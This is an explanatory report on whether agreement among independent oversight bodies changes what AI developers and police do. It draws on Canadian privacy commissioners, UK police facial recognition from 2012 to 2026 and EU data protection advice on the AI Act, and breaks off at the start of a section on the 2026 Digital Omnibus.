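# Independent oversight bodies that agree, and whether their agreement constrains AI developers

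## What independent oversight bodies can do, and why their agreement might matter

An independent oversight body is a public or outside organisation that checks how a government or company uses its power, without taking direction from that government or company. Canada has fourteen that deal with privacy: a federal commissioner, and a commissioner or ombudsman in every province and territory. On 2 May 2022, all fourteen signed a joint statement, the Federal, Provincial and Territorial Privacy Commissioners' *Recommended legal framework for police agencies' use of facial recognition* (2022). They asked for a law on software that identifies people by matching their faces against stored images. The law would list what police could use the software for, and forbid its use on peaceful protesters or for mass surveillance. They also wanted an independent body that could audit the police, issue orders,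 and approve each new programme, or at least be notified of it, before it started.

That October a committee of the Canadian House of Commons went further. It asked for a moratorium on facial recognition by federal police and industry unless the privacy commissioner or the courts had examined the use first, according to Biometric Update's *Canadian lawmakers recommend moratorium, regulations for facial recognition use*. In December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Alberta, fitted 50 officers with body cameras that recognise faces. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, objected that the force had not obtained her approval. The force replied that a trial did not need it, as Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports. In October 2026 the Law Commission of Ontario finished the first comprehensive study of AI in Canadian criminal justice, with 29 recommendations,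 according to its *Project Overview*. These include new legislation and a provincial authority to oversee the systems, according to CBA National Magazine's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026). The gap the commissioners had identified in 2022 evidently remained, at least in Ontario.

Nobody was legally required to do what the fourteen commissioners asked. The federal Privacy Act, which covers the national police, has had no substantial update since 1982 and gives the federal commissioner minimal enforcement powers, according to IAPP's *Biometric promises, regulatory gaps*. The governments may also have had decent reasons for taking their time. The commissioners accepted that the technology can help police solve serious crimes and find missing people. Unlike governments, privacy commissioners do not answer to voters for unsolved crimes.

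Agreement here means that several oversight bodies reach the same criticism, together or separately. Leverage means the ability to change what the criticised party does, not just to get a hearing. The Canadian commissioners agreed completely but had very little leverage, partly because of how such bodies are set up.

### What independence consists of

Independence comes in degrees, and a body can be free in one respect and dependent in another. If the executive (the ministers, departments and agencies that run a government, as distinct from its legislature and courts) appoints the head of the body alone, it can choose someone unlikely to challenge it. The rules for removal matter at least as much, and probably more. A commissioner whom a minister can dismiss at any time has to consider that risk before every critical report. Removal protection, a rule that allows dismissal only for stated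 causes such as misconduct, takes away that concern.

Money offers a quieter way to the same end. A minister who cannot dismiss a commissioner may still be able to cut the office's budget, and a private evaluator that lives on fees from the companies it inspects has customers to keep. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, ask of anyone who checks an AI company from outside that they be neither on its payroll nor answerable to it, even when they work inside its building. That is now a practical matter. In September 2026, they report, the head of Anthropic committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access on the level of an employee. (Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.)

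Such access would help, because a body that sees only what the company hands over can be independent and still know very little. But it also places evaluators alongside the people whose work they are reviewing, which could weaken their independence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) examines outside organisations that would do this kind of checking, and two of its four research questions concern access to proprietary information and financial independence.

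What an oversight body can do also depends on its staff. An office with strong legal powers but no engineers has to take the company's word for most things. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the government's plan for a new oversight body but wanted to know whether its resources and expertise would match its responsibilities. A body that can only advise also depends almost entirely on its right to publish, because a report that a minister can suppress puts no pressure on that minister.

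An independent body can still be wrong. Rules against removal protect a mistaken commissioner as well as a brave one, and an elected government can fairly complain when an official whom voters cannot remove keeps blocking what it promised them.

### From advice to consent

An independent body can speak freely, but its powers determine whether anyone has to act on what it says. Rosenbacke and colleagues take the strict view that control requires someone who can prevent or interrupt an action while there is still time to change the outcome, so the ability to warn, audit, publish or recommend is not enough. Most oversight bodies can do more than speak but do not have full control in this sense.

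Advisory power is the weakest kind. The body may report or recommend, but the recipient need not act. On 29 October 2026, Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators (2026) jointly called for the responsible use of AI in health. They urged their governments to review or adopt legislation on the subject and to consult them while drafting it, but the governments are not required to reply.

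Non-binding advice can still work when there is other pressure to follow it. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain that banks tend to follow even non-binding guidance from a financial regulator because they are already on its register and can expect the point to come up at the next supervisory meeting. One expert they interviewed described a recommendation on AI transparency from Chile's consumer agency. Companies resisted it at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI.

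A deadline for replying adds a little pressure, though a government that misses it faces embarrassment but no fine. The UK government has two months to respond to a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator on 14 September 2026. On 1 December, campaigners told the prime minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that the reply had been due on 14 November and had not appeared.

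An act-or-explain duty is stronger. It legally requires the recipient to follow a recommendation or publish reasons for not doing so. For example, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can make recommendations that require the UK's two main financial regulators to comply or explain why they haven't. The recipient can still refuse, but others can then criticize its reasons. Schwab and colleagues use a similar label, "comply-or-explain", for recommendations from a body that also holds enforcement powers. They found 32 of these among the 382 provisions on general-purpose AI that they mapped.

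A body with binding power can issue orders, impose fines or prohibit conduct, and courts will enforce its decisions. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, gives authorities considerable binding power. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), they can fine a company or require it to correct a fault, restrict access to a model or withdraw it from the market. In some circumstances they can bypass the company and ask third parties to restrict the interfaces customers use to reach the system.

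Consent power works earlier, by letting a body hold up a particular step, such as a merger or a product release, until the company or agency has met its concerns. Quebec has something close to it. Anyone who wants to create a database of biometric data, such as faceprints, must tell the province's privacy regulator beforehand, and the regulator can forbid the database from coming into service. But if the regulator does nothing, the database goes ahead. Under pre-authorisation, one of the two options that the Canadian commissioners put forward in 2022, a regulator's silence would have counted as a refusal. The quarrel in Edmonton was also about prior approval. McLeod thought the police needed hers before the trial, and the police disagreed.

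In practice, the difference between consent power and binding power is delay. A company facing a possible fine can often carry on as before while a regulator investigates and a court hears the appeal, but a company that needs consent has to wait. Companies dislike waiting, and they have a point, since a slow or timid regulator can hold up a useful product without suffering any consequences itself.

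An oversight body may also have a power formally but not in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". That seems unfair to a regulator whose threats work so well that it never has to carry them out. They partly concede this, since the figure they most want to see is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop anything.

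### Why so many bodies oversee AI

Few of these bodies were created to oversee AI. Legislatures set up privacy commissioners to protect personal information and financial regulators to keep banks sound, and then AI became relevant to all of their work at once. Schwab and colleagues studied 144 bodies that help govern general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions. Close to four in five existed before they took on that role, and just under half hold full enforcement powers.

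Governments had sensible reasons for using existing regulators. These regulators know the firms, have legal powers over them and have a mandate to prevent at least some of the harms, so they can start without waiting for a new law. But they are still limited by their original roles. Schwab and colleagues give the example of incident reporting, where even a serious AI failure may not be covered by any regulator's rules if it leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious transaction.

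Constitutions and political choices further increase the number of oversight bodies. Canada has fourteen privacy regulators because its provinces and territories have their own. The UK relies on its existing sector regulators, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. The EU has a single AI Act but divides enforcement between its own institutions and those of the member states. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so federal agencies use older powers and the states supply many of the binding rules.

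The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many British regulators have responsibility for some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner described his own area as "cluttered". This fragmentation gives several bodies the chance to notice the same problem from different sides, but each can usually act only on its own part of it, and some of the bodies that agree will have no power to act at all.

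### Agreement as evidence

Suppose five regulators examine an AI system and all call it unsafe. Their agreement is much stronger evidence than one regulator's judgment if they worked separately, but hardly stronger if they all relied on the same consultant's report.

A piece of standard statistics shows how much is lost. Treat each body's opinion as an estimate of some quantity, such as how often a camera misidentifies people, and suppose that every estimate misses the truth by a random error with the same variance, σ² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter). The average of n estimates with unrelated errors has a variance of σ²/n. Now let the errors of any two bodies have correlation r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. The variance of the average becomes

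σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

To find how many independent opinions would be equally informative, call that number m, set the expression equal to σ²/m and solve:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With five bodies and r = 0.6, m is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more bodies barely raises m, because it can't exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here. The table lists m for other cases.

| Bodies that agree | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
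|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 14 | 14 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Any number, at most | no limit | 5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

We can't calculate r from a joint statement, but how the bodies worked gives some idea of it. The Canadian commissioners held one consultation on one draft and received 29 written submissions. They did some of the work separately: Ontario's office held its own roundtable, and those in British Columbia and Quebec talked to police in their provinces. Still, all fourteen have much the same job, and protecting privacy for a living can bias them all in the same direction. Their fourteen signatures are probably worth only a few independent ones. The Law Commission of Ontario approached the subject through criminal law and heard from more than 1,400 people, according to CBA National Magazine. Its support likely adds more than a fifteenth privacy commissioner's would.

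How much the bodies' agreement matters depends on whether their errors are correlated, which agreement alone cannot show. Regulators may agree because the facts are overwhelming or because they copied one another, and the two cases look the same from outside. A critic who wants to discount their agreement needs to show that the bodies relied on a shared source.

The calculation also applies only to questions with a true answer, such as how often a camera misidentifies people. Whether catching more burglars justifies scanning a crowd is a question about what people value, and a legislature has a better claim to decide that than any number of commissioners. An elected government could reasonably overrule the oversight bodies even if they were right about every risk.

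### Agreement as pressure

A company that thinks all its critics are wrong may still give in if defying them costs too much. Imagine one that cares only about money. It complies when compliance costs less than the fines it expects to pay, and to get the expected fines it adds up, for every body that might act,

chance of a fine × size of the fine × share collected

The last term is easy to forget. A regulator can announce a fine and never collect it, for instance because the company keeps no assets where the regulator's courts can seize them.

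If three bodies each have a 20% chance of imposing a £20 million fine, and each would collect half of it, a company can expect to pay each body 0.2 × £20 million × 0.5, or £2 million, for a total of £6 million. If compliance costs £10 million, the company carries on as before. With six such bodies, the expected total rises to £12 million and the company complies. If none of the bodies can collect anything, the expected total is zero however many there are.

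Better collection can also change the company's mind. If the original three regulators collected their fines in full, the total would reach £12 million, the same as if the number of regulators doubled. Bodies with only advisory power add nothing to this total, however many there are.

Shared sources make regulators' agreement weaker evidence, but they don't change the expected total of the fines. Three regulators who copied their case from one another tell the public little, yet their fines cost just as much, and the expected bill is £6 million whether or not their decisions are correlated. That total is only right if each regulator's estimated chance of imposing a fine accounts for the effect of the others' actions. If regulators tend to hold back once a colleague has acted, or if the law forbids punishing the same conduct twice, a sixth body's 20% chance may be close to zero.

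The model is crude. Among other things, it omits reputation and courts. Customers, investors and potential recruits may care that several watchdogs agree, even when none of them can impose a fine. The Chilean chatbots changed, though Schwab and colleagues mention no fine. Courts can order a company to stop, and can punish it again if it pays the penalty and continues. They can also overturn a regulator's decision or delay it for years, so their involvement does not always hurt the company.

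Losing market access could outweigh everything else in the sum. If one authority has a 10% chance of shutting a company out of a market that earns it £200 million a year, one year's exclusion adds £20 million to the expected cost of defiance, more than all six fines together. Nobody has to collect that money, because the company never earns it.

Finally, agreement may persuade a legislature to supply the powers that the bodies lack. This matters most when the criticised party is part of the state, since a police force has no profits to protect and the sum above is little help in predicting how it will behave. The Canadian commissioners asked for legislation in 2022. British ministers have now promised a Police Reform Bill that would put police facial recognition on a clear legal footing, under an oversight body with powers to make forces comply. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner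 was waiting for the bill in November 2026.

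## Police facial recognition in the United Kingdom, 2012 to 2026

British watchdogs had been asking for something like the Police Reform Bill for more than a decade. The dispute began over the photographs that police in England and Wales take of people they arrest, which they usually keep whether or not a conviction follows. In June 2012 two people won a High Court case, *R (RMC and FJ) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, after the Metropolitan Police (the Met, London's main force) refused to delete theirs. Neither arrest had led to a conviction, and one of the two was 12 years old when arrested. The judges held that the Met's policy breached the right to private life, partly because it hardly distinguished convicted people from everyone else. They gave the force time to write a new policy, which they expected to take "months, not years".

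In February 2017 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published a new national policy that let people without a conviction ask a force to delete their photograph. The force would normally agree, but people had to know they could ask. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 had already required forces to delete most unconvicted people's DNA and fingerprint records without a request, but it did not cover photographs. Ministers told MPs in 2018 that staff would have to find and delete the photographs by hand, and that the cost was hard to justify.

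### A database outside the commissioner's remit

The same Act created a Biometrics Commissioner to oversee DNA and fingerprints, and a Surveillance Camera Commissioner to encourage good practice with cameras in public places. Neither was responsible for custody photographs, but by early 2015 Alastair MacGregor, the first Biometrics Commissioner, had disclosed that police forces had put more than 12 million of them on the shared Police National Database and could search them with facial recognition software.

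The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee took up MacGregor's complaint in March 2015 and asked the government to extend his remit to photographs. In July 2019 it called for a moratorium on live facial recognition until Parliament had legislated. MacGregor and the committee had only advisory power. The Home Office did not extend the remit, and the trials of live facial recognition continued.

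The database has kept growing, and POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, put it at over 16.5 million facial records in 2026. To search it, police submit a picture of a suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera, and the software lists the stored faces most like it. An operator checks the list and passes any likely match to investigators. Police call this retrospective facial recognition. Live facial recognition scans everyone who walks past a camera and compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The Home Office's factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), describes a third type, in which an officer starts a check on a particular person.

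### The *Bridges* case

By 2017 South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police were testing live facial recognition on the public. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, investigated the two trials and published a formal opinion in October 2019, according to its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*. Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, asked the government for a binding statutory code.

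Instead of only asking, the ICO could have ordered a police force to correct how it handles personal data, or fined it. The main law enforcement work that the ICO listed for the Home Office in 2026 included an enforcement notice against Clearview AI, an American company that collected faces from the internet, but none against a police force over facial recognition. The ICO may have doubted that it would win, because data protection law lets police process faces when this is "strictly necessary" for law enforcement, and a force that can point to arrests can argue for a long time about what that means.

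Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whose face South Wales Police had probably scanned twice, sued the force with the support of the campaign group Liberty. He lost in the High Court in 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found for him on three of his five grounds, after hearing from the Information Commissioner's Office and the Surveillance Camera Commissioner. The judges held that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. They also found that its assessment of the risks to people's data was deficient, and that it had breached its equality duty by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

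*Bridges* changed police practice more than any of the earlier reports. Forces had to rewrite their policies, and in 2022 the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, issued national guidance on watchlists and locations. But the judges had rejected the argument that the scanning was disproportionate and had not asked for an Act of Parliament. South Wales Police said it could work with the judgment and did not appeal. The watchdogs still wanted legislation, but the government could now say that better documentation was enough.

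### Attempts to reduce the number of watchdogs

The Home Office gave the two commissioners' jobs to one person, Fraser Sampson, in March 2021. That autumn the government consulted on moving his functions to the ICO, and in 2022 it introduced a data protection bill that would have abolished both offices. The bill would also have moved the casework on DNA and fingerprints to another commissioner and removed the code of practice for surveillance cameras. Ministers said they wanted a simpler system.

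In March 2022 the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee published *Technology rules?*, a report on algorithms in policing and the courts. The committee counted more than 30 public bodies, initiatives and programmes with some role in governing these algorithms. It wanted to reduce them to a single national body established in statute, and to create a compulsory public register of the algorithms in use. The government rejected most of the recommendations that June, saying that existing law and regulators were adequate.

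The bill to abolish the commissioners lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, but the office had already been weakened. Sampson left in 2023, an interim successor served for less than a year, and then ministers left the post empty until William Webster took it up in 2025. In his reply to a later Home Office consultation, *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, Webster (2026) explains that only the commissioner may decide certain police applications to keep biometric records, so a considerable backlog built up while the post was empty. A minister who wants less oversight can delay an appointment, which rules on dismissal do not prevent.

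### Scotland's commissioner

In Scotland, by contrast, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020 created a commissioner whom the Scottish Parliament nominates and whose remit covers photographs as well as DNA and fingerprints. Police Scotland has had to comply with a statutory code of practice since November 2022. Anyone who thinks the police have broken the code in handling their data can complain to the commissioner, who can issue a compliance notice and go to court if the police ignore it.

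In England and Wales, police need only "have regard to" the surveillance camera code, and the commissioner cannot enforce it. Someone who objects to a custody photograph can ask the force to delete it or complain to the ICO, but the Biometrics Commissioner cannot order the force to delete it.

The effect of the Scottish arrangements on police conduct is harder to judge. Police Scotland was not using live facial recognition when the code took effect, so the commissioner did not have to confront an established programme that had led to hundreds of arrests. The Scottish remit also does not cover the Home Office. Forces across the UK search the same Police National Database, and the commissioner cannot order ministers in London to replace its software.

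### Bias in the database's software

That limit became important in December 2025, when the Home Office published test results for the software that searches the database, alongside a consultation on a new law. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, had run the tests. At one of the settings tested, a search for a white person who was not in the database produced a false match 0.04% of the time. The rate was 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people, the latter more than a hundred times the rate for white people.

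The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports only pairs that score above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold removes false matches but also loses some true ones. The Guardian reported that month that police leaders had ordered a higher threshold in 2024 because of the bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained. With the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced possible matches had fallen from 56% to 14%.

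The ICO did not know about the bias until the week before it commented. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told her office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies about facial recognition. She asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. Although the ICO can fine police forces, it had to wait for the people who ran the system to disclose the main known defect.

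The Home Office did not dispute the finding. Its published summary, *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, reports that police were confident that training and operating practices protected the public from the bias. The reasoning is that a biased list does little harm if a person checks it properly before police act on it. The Home Office also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces but cannot give them orders, to look into the matter.

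The inspectors' report of November 2026 weakens that defence. The inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries before they acted on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action. Some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office says it has tested a replacement and found it accurate and free of bias, but forces will not get it until 2027.

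### What the ICO's audits achieved

Meanwhile, the ICO had started to inspect forces itself, beginning with South Wales and Gwent in 2025. Announcing the results, the ICO (2025) wrote that facial recognition "does not operate in a legal vacuum", since data protection law already requires any use of people's faces to be lawful, fair and proportionate. It was broadly encouraged by what it found, but Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* notes that the ICO had agreed the scope of the audit with the two forces beforehand.

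By August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and was more critical in tone. Keaney said that "significant improvements are still needed", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Forces complied better when they used live recognition than when they searched the database. The ICO wanted clearer senior responsibility, more training and better records. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

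This is a much better response than the Commons and Lords committees got. The recommendations were narrower, and forces could follow most of them by running their systems more carefully, without using them less. Forces also knew that the ICO could follow a recommendation with an order. *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the ICO gave the Met a reprimand and an enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to Auror, a platform outside the force. Accepting a recommendation "in part" can mean very little, so the ICO will have to check what the forces did.

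Essex Police paused live facial recognition without being ordered to. It did so before the ICO arrived, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Later tests were fairly reassuring about bias. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the share of people the system correctly recognised ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for black men, and that the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

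The Essex tests also show that a longer watchlist produces more false alerts. With 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the system raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 5,700. With 1,800 faces, the rate was one in 57,000. The software compares each passer-by with every face on the list, so a list ten times as long creates about ten times as many chances of a false match. In a crowd of 470,000, those rates would mean about 80 false alerts with the longer list and about 8 with the shorter one. *Bridges* had required forces to write down whom they could put on a watchlist, but forces still largely decided how long the list was.

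### The case for the police and the government

Police had good reasons to want the technology. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met tested live facial recognition cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people walked past them and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is roughly one arrest for every 2,700 people, but those arrested included people wanted for rape and kidnap, and most passers-by were not delayed. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), ministers say that crime in the area fell by 10.5% on the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

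The arrests are better evidence than the fall in crime. A comparison with the year before doesn't separate the effect of the cameras from the effects of the extra officers near them or of changes across the rest of London. Measuring the cameras' contribution would require at least a comparison with a similar area without them.

The oversight bodies also disagreed about how much police should use facial recognition. In 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and to check images against the available databases before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). The inspectorate's job includes asking whether police solve crimes, so it noticed evidence that forces weren't using, while a privacy regulator might have focused on unnecessary searches. The inspectorate's two reports are compatible,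 since a force can search more often and check the results more carefully. But a minister in 2025 could truthfully say that one oversight body wanted more facial recognition while others wanted less.

Public opinion also gave ministers some support. The ICO's research found that people generally accept police use of facial recognition if it is accurate and has proper safeguards. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, sees it as treating millions of innocent people like suspects. Both could be right about the facts and still disagree about how much intrusion an arrest justifies. Big Brother Watch's better argument is that Parliament never settled that question, because it has passed no law specifically on live facial recognition.

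In April 2026 the High Court also sided with the police, rejecting a challenge to the Met's policy by Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the force had stopped after a mistaken match, and the director of Big Brother Watch. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the equality regulator for Great Britain, had intervened to argue that the policy was unlawful, but an intervener can only try to persuade the judge.

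The ruling counts against the watchdogs' view of the law, at least as it applied to the Met's policy. It doesn't settle whether the law was adequate, because a policy can satisfy the Human Rights Act and still leave each force to decide matters that Parliament might prefer to decide for all of them.

In June 2026 the Met announced it would install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Critics accused the police of "rushing ahead" without regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026). But the Met had just won in court and did not need any oversight body's approval to add more cameras. The ICO could order changes only if it found the force was breaking data protection law.

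### The plan of November 2026

In the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026, ministers proposed a single oversight body that could set standards, investigate misuse and enforce compliance, much as the Lords committee had wanted in 2022. They envisaged merging Webster's office with the Forensic Science Regulator, who sets standards for scientific evidence. On 4 November 2026 ministers confirmed the new body. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), it will take over and expand the functions of existing watchdogs and will have powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

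The law would permit police to use facial recognition only when this is "intelligence led and proportionate", which the Home Office explains as having reason to believe wanted people could be in the area. Independent testers would have to check the software for bias by age, sex and race. In extreme cases, the new body could ask a court for an injunction against a force that broke the rules.

An injunction is binding, but the cameras could keep running while the body discovered the breach, decided that it was extreme and persuaded a judge. Webster had asked for a regulator that could first send a force a compliance notice saying what to put right, then instruct it to stop using the technology if the harm was serious, and go to court only as a last resort. He also wanted the riskiest uses to need the regulator's authorisation in advance.

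The watchdogs had disagreed about the design of the new regulator. Webster wanted it to have "primacy" in policing and to write its own code of practice. The ICO preferred the Home Secretary to write the code and Parliament to approve it, so that the people responsible for policy would settle any conflict between regulators' demands. It also feared that a second regulator with overlapping duties might contradict it. Ministers chose something closer to the ICO's view, and will write the code themselves in consultation with the new regulator. The drawback is that the department that pays for the camera vans will also write the rules the regulator applies to them.

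Webster and the ICO also disagreed about the statute. Webster wanted the Act to set out principles and leave the rules for each technology to secondary legislation and codes, because an Act about today's cameras would soon be out of date. The ICO wanted specific rules on when police may use each tool. It replied in effect that data protection law already consists of general principles, and that a second set might add little. Both positions are sensible, and ministers could choose either and claim a watchdog's support.

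The table lists the main requests and how far the November announcement met them.

| Request | Who asked | Position after 4 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A specific law on police facial recognition | Commons committee, Webster | Promised in the Police Reform Bill |
| One specialist oversight body | Lords committee, Webster | Promised |
| Independent tests for bias | Webster, ICO | Promised |
| Power to make a force stop | Webster | Court injunction, in extreme cases |
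| Approval before high-risk uses | Webster | Absent from the announcement |
| Use only for very serious offences | Webster | Absent; police need only use it proportionately |
| Legal rules on keeping custody photographs | Webster and his predecessors | Absent from the announcement |
| Deputies who can act if the post is empty | Webster | Absent from the announcement |
| A legal duty to consult the ICO on the code | ICO | Absent from the announcement |
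| Enough money and expertise | Webster | No figure given |

Some of these may yet appear in the bill. On 17 November the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner said that he was "very supportive" of the plan's direction, but he listed further questions that it left open, including how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the code, and who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable. The choice between Act and code matters because ministers can revise a code more easily.

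Webster, the commissioner, also asked how the rules would be enforced on businesses. He had wanted shops and other private users under the same regime as the police, since police often rely on footage from cameras they don't own. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the bill would apply to policing and some safeguarding work in England and Wales, while businesses would get their own code. Webster welcomed the second code, but nobody has yet said what would happen to a shop that ignored it.

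### Why the government changed its mind

The government thought existing law was adequate in 2022, but by December 2025 it was consulting on a new law. Watchdogs and parliamentary committees had made much the same requests in 2015, 2019 and 2022 without success, so something other than the watchdogs' agreement must have changed. Their agreement may still have contributed, since the government's plan resembles what they had asked for and the Home Office lists commissioners and regulators among those it consulted while drawing it up.

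Litigation partly explains the plan. *Bridges* showed that a court could find a force's rules inadequate, and the Thompson case was still pending when the consultation began. But ministers went ahead after the Met won that case in April, which suggests that fear of losing it was not their main motive. They may still have worried about claims against other forces, since the ruling concerned the Met's policy. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live recognition, according to POST, and the commissioner had seen differences in practice between them.

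Police also needed legal certainty much more than before. Forces had deployed live facial recognition 613 times between 2015 and September 2025, and 463 of those deployments came in 2024 and 2025 (Jacques, 2025, *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*). A force about to buy vans, train staff and mount permanent cameras has more need to know that a judge won't stop it next year than a force running an occasional trial. The November announcement included a reminder that the government was spending £11 million to triple the number of vans, and the Home Office said the new framework would help police adopt new surveillance technologies.

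The ministers' announcement is weak evidence of their motives, because they would stress the benefits to the police in any case. Labour ministers, who took office in July 2024, also had no need to defend their predecessors' view that existing law was enough. Deployments were multiplying at the same time, so it is difficult to separate the influence of that growth from the influence of the change of government.

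Still, the police's wish for certainty seems the best explanation of the timing, and it fits the table fairly well. Ministers promised a statute and a national code, which give forces clearer permission, but not approval in advance or a limit to very serious offences, which would slow forces down or rule out some deployments. The watchdogs probably had more influence over the content than the timing. Without their years of complaint, a law written for the convenience of the police might not have included an oversight body that could take a force to court.

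Custody photographs are a further test, because the police have little to gain from deleting them. The watchdogs agreed on the issue, MPs supported them, and the High Court had ruled on it in 2012. In February 2026, Webster asked for clear legal rules on keeping the pictures. He described this as an ongoing concern of his predecessors and said that police were working on the problem. Bot Mutiny reports that in November the inspectors found forces still keeping custody photographs they should have deleted.

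## EU data protection authorities and the 2026 changes to the AI Act

British watchdogs had to persuade the Home Office, which ran the software they were criticising and also decided whether to propose a law. Data protection authorities in the European Union are in a better position. They advise the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, but the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can amend a draft and must both agree to it before it becomes law.

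Two bodies give this advice. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the heads of the national data protection authorities. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, and also sits on the Board. Parliament and the Council jointly appoint the Supervisor for five years, and only the EU's Court of Justice can dismiss the Supervisor early.

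A 2018 EU regulation requires the Commission to consult the Supervisor after proposing any law that affects people's data protection rights. If the proposal is particularly important, the Commission may also consult the Board, and the two bodies then write a joint opinion, normally within eight weeks. The Commission doesn't have to follow the advice or explain why it hasn't. The advice also arrives after the Commission has published its proposal, so it is mainly useful to Parliament and the Council.

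A joint opinion has the authority of some thirty regulators, but, like the Canadian commissioners' joint statement, it probably provides only as much evidence as a few independent opinions would.

### The ban they asked for in 2021

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft banned police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" (mainly live facial recognition) in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing children and preventing terrorist attacks.

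The EDPB and EDPS thought the exceptions were far too wide. In Joint Opinion 5/2021, published in June 2021, they called for a general ban on using AI to recognise people in public spaces by their faces, voices, gait or other physical and behavioural traits. The ban would have covered companies as well as police, and recorded footage as well as live cameras. They argued that people would otherwise lose any expectation of being anonymous in public.

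Parliament went a long way towards this in June 2023, when it voted for a ban without exceptions on live biometric identification in public. Governments in the Council wanted their police to be able to use it, and the two institutions compromised in the Act they adopted in 2024. Police may use live identification to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser. The ban does not apply to companies, although data protection law still restricts what they can do.

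The two bodies did not get their ban, but the compromise was stricter than any rule in force in Britain. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use live identification. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in emergencies, when police have 24 hours to request approval. In Britain, Webster was still asking in 2026 for prior approval of the riskiest uses.

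### The Commission's case for simplification

The AI Act's strictest general rules cover "high-risk" systems. The rules for systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, education, policing and border control, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, were to follow a year later. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to amend the Act through a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

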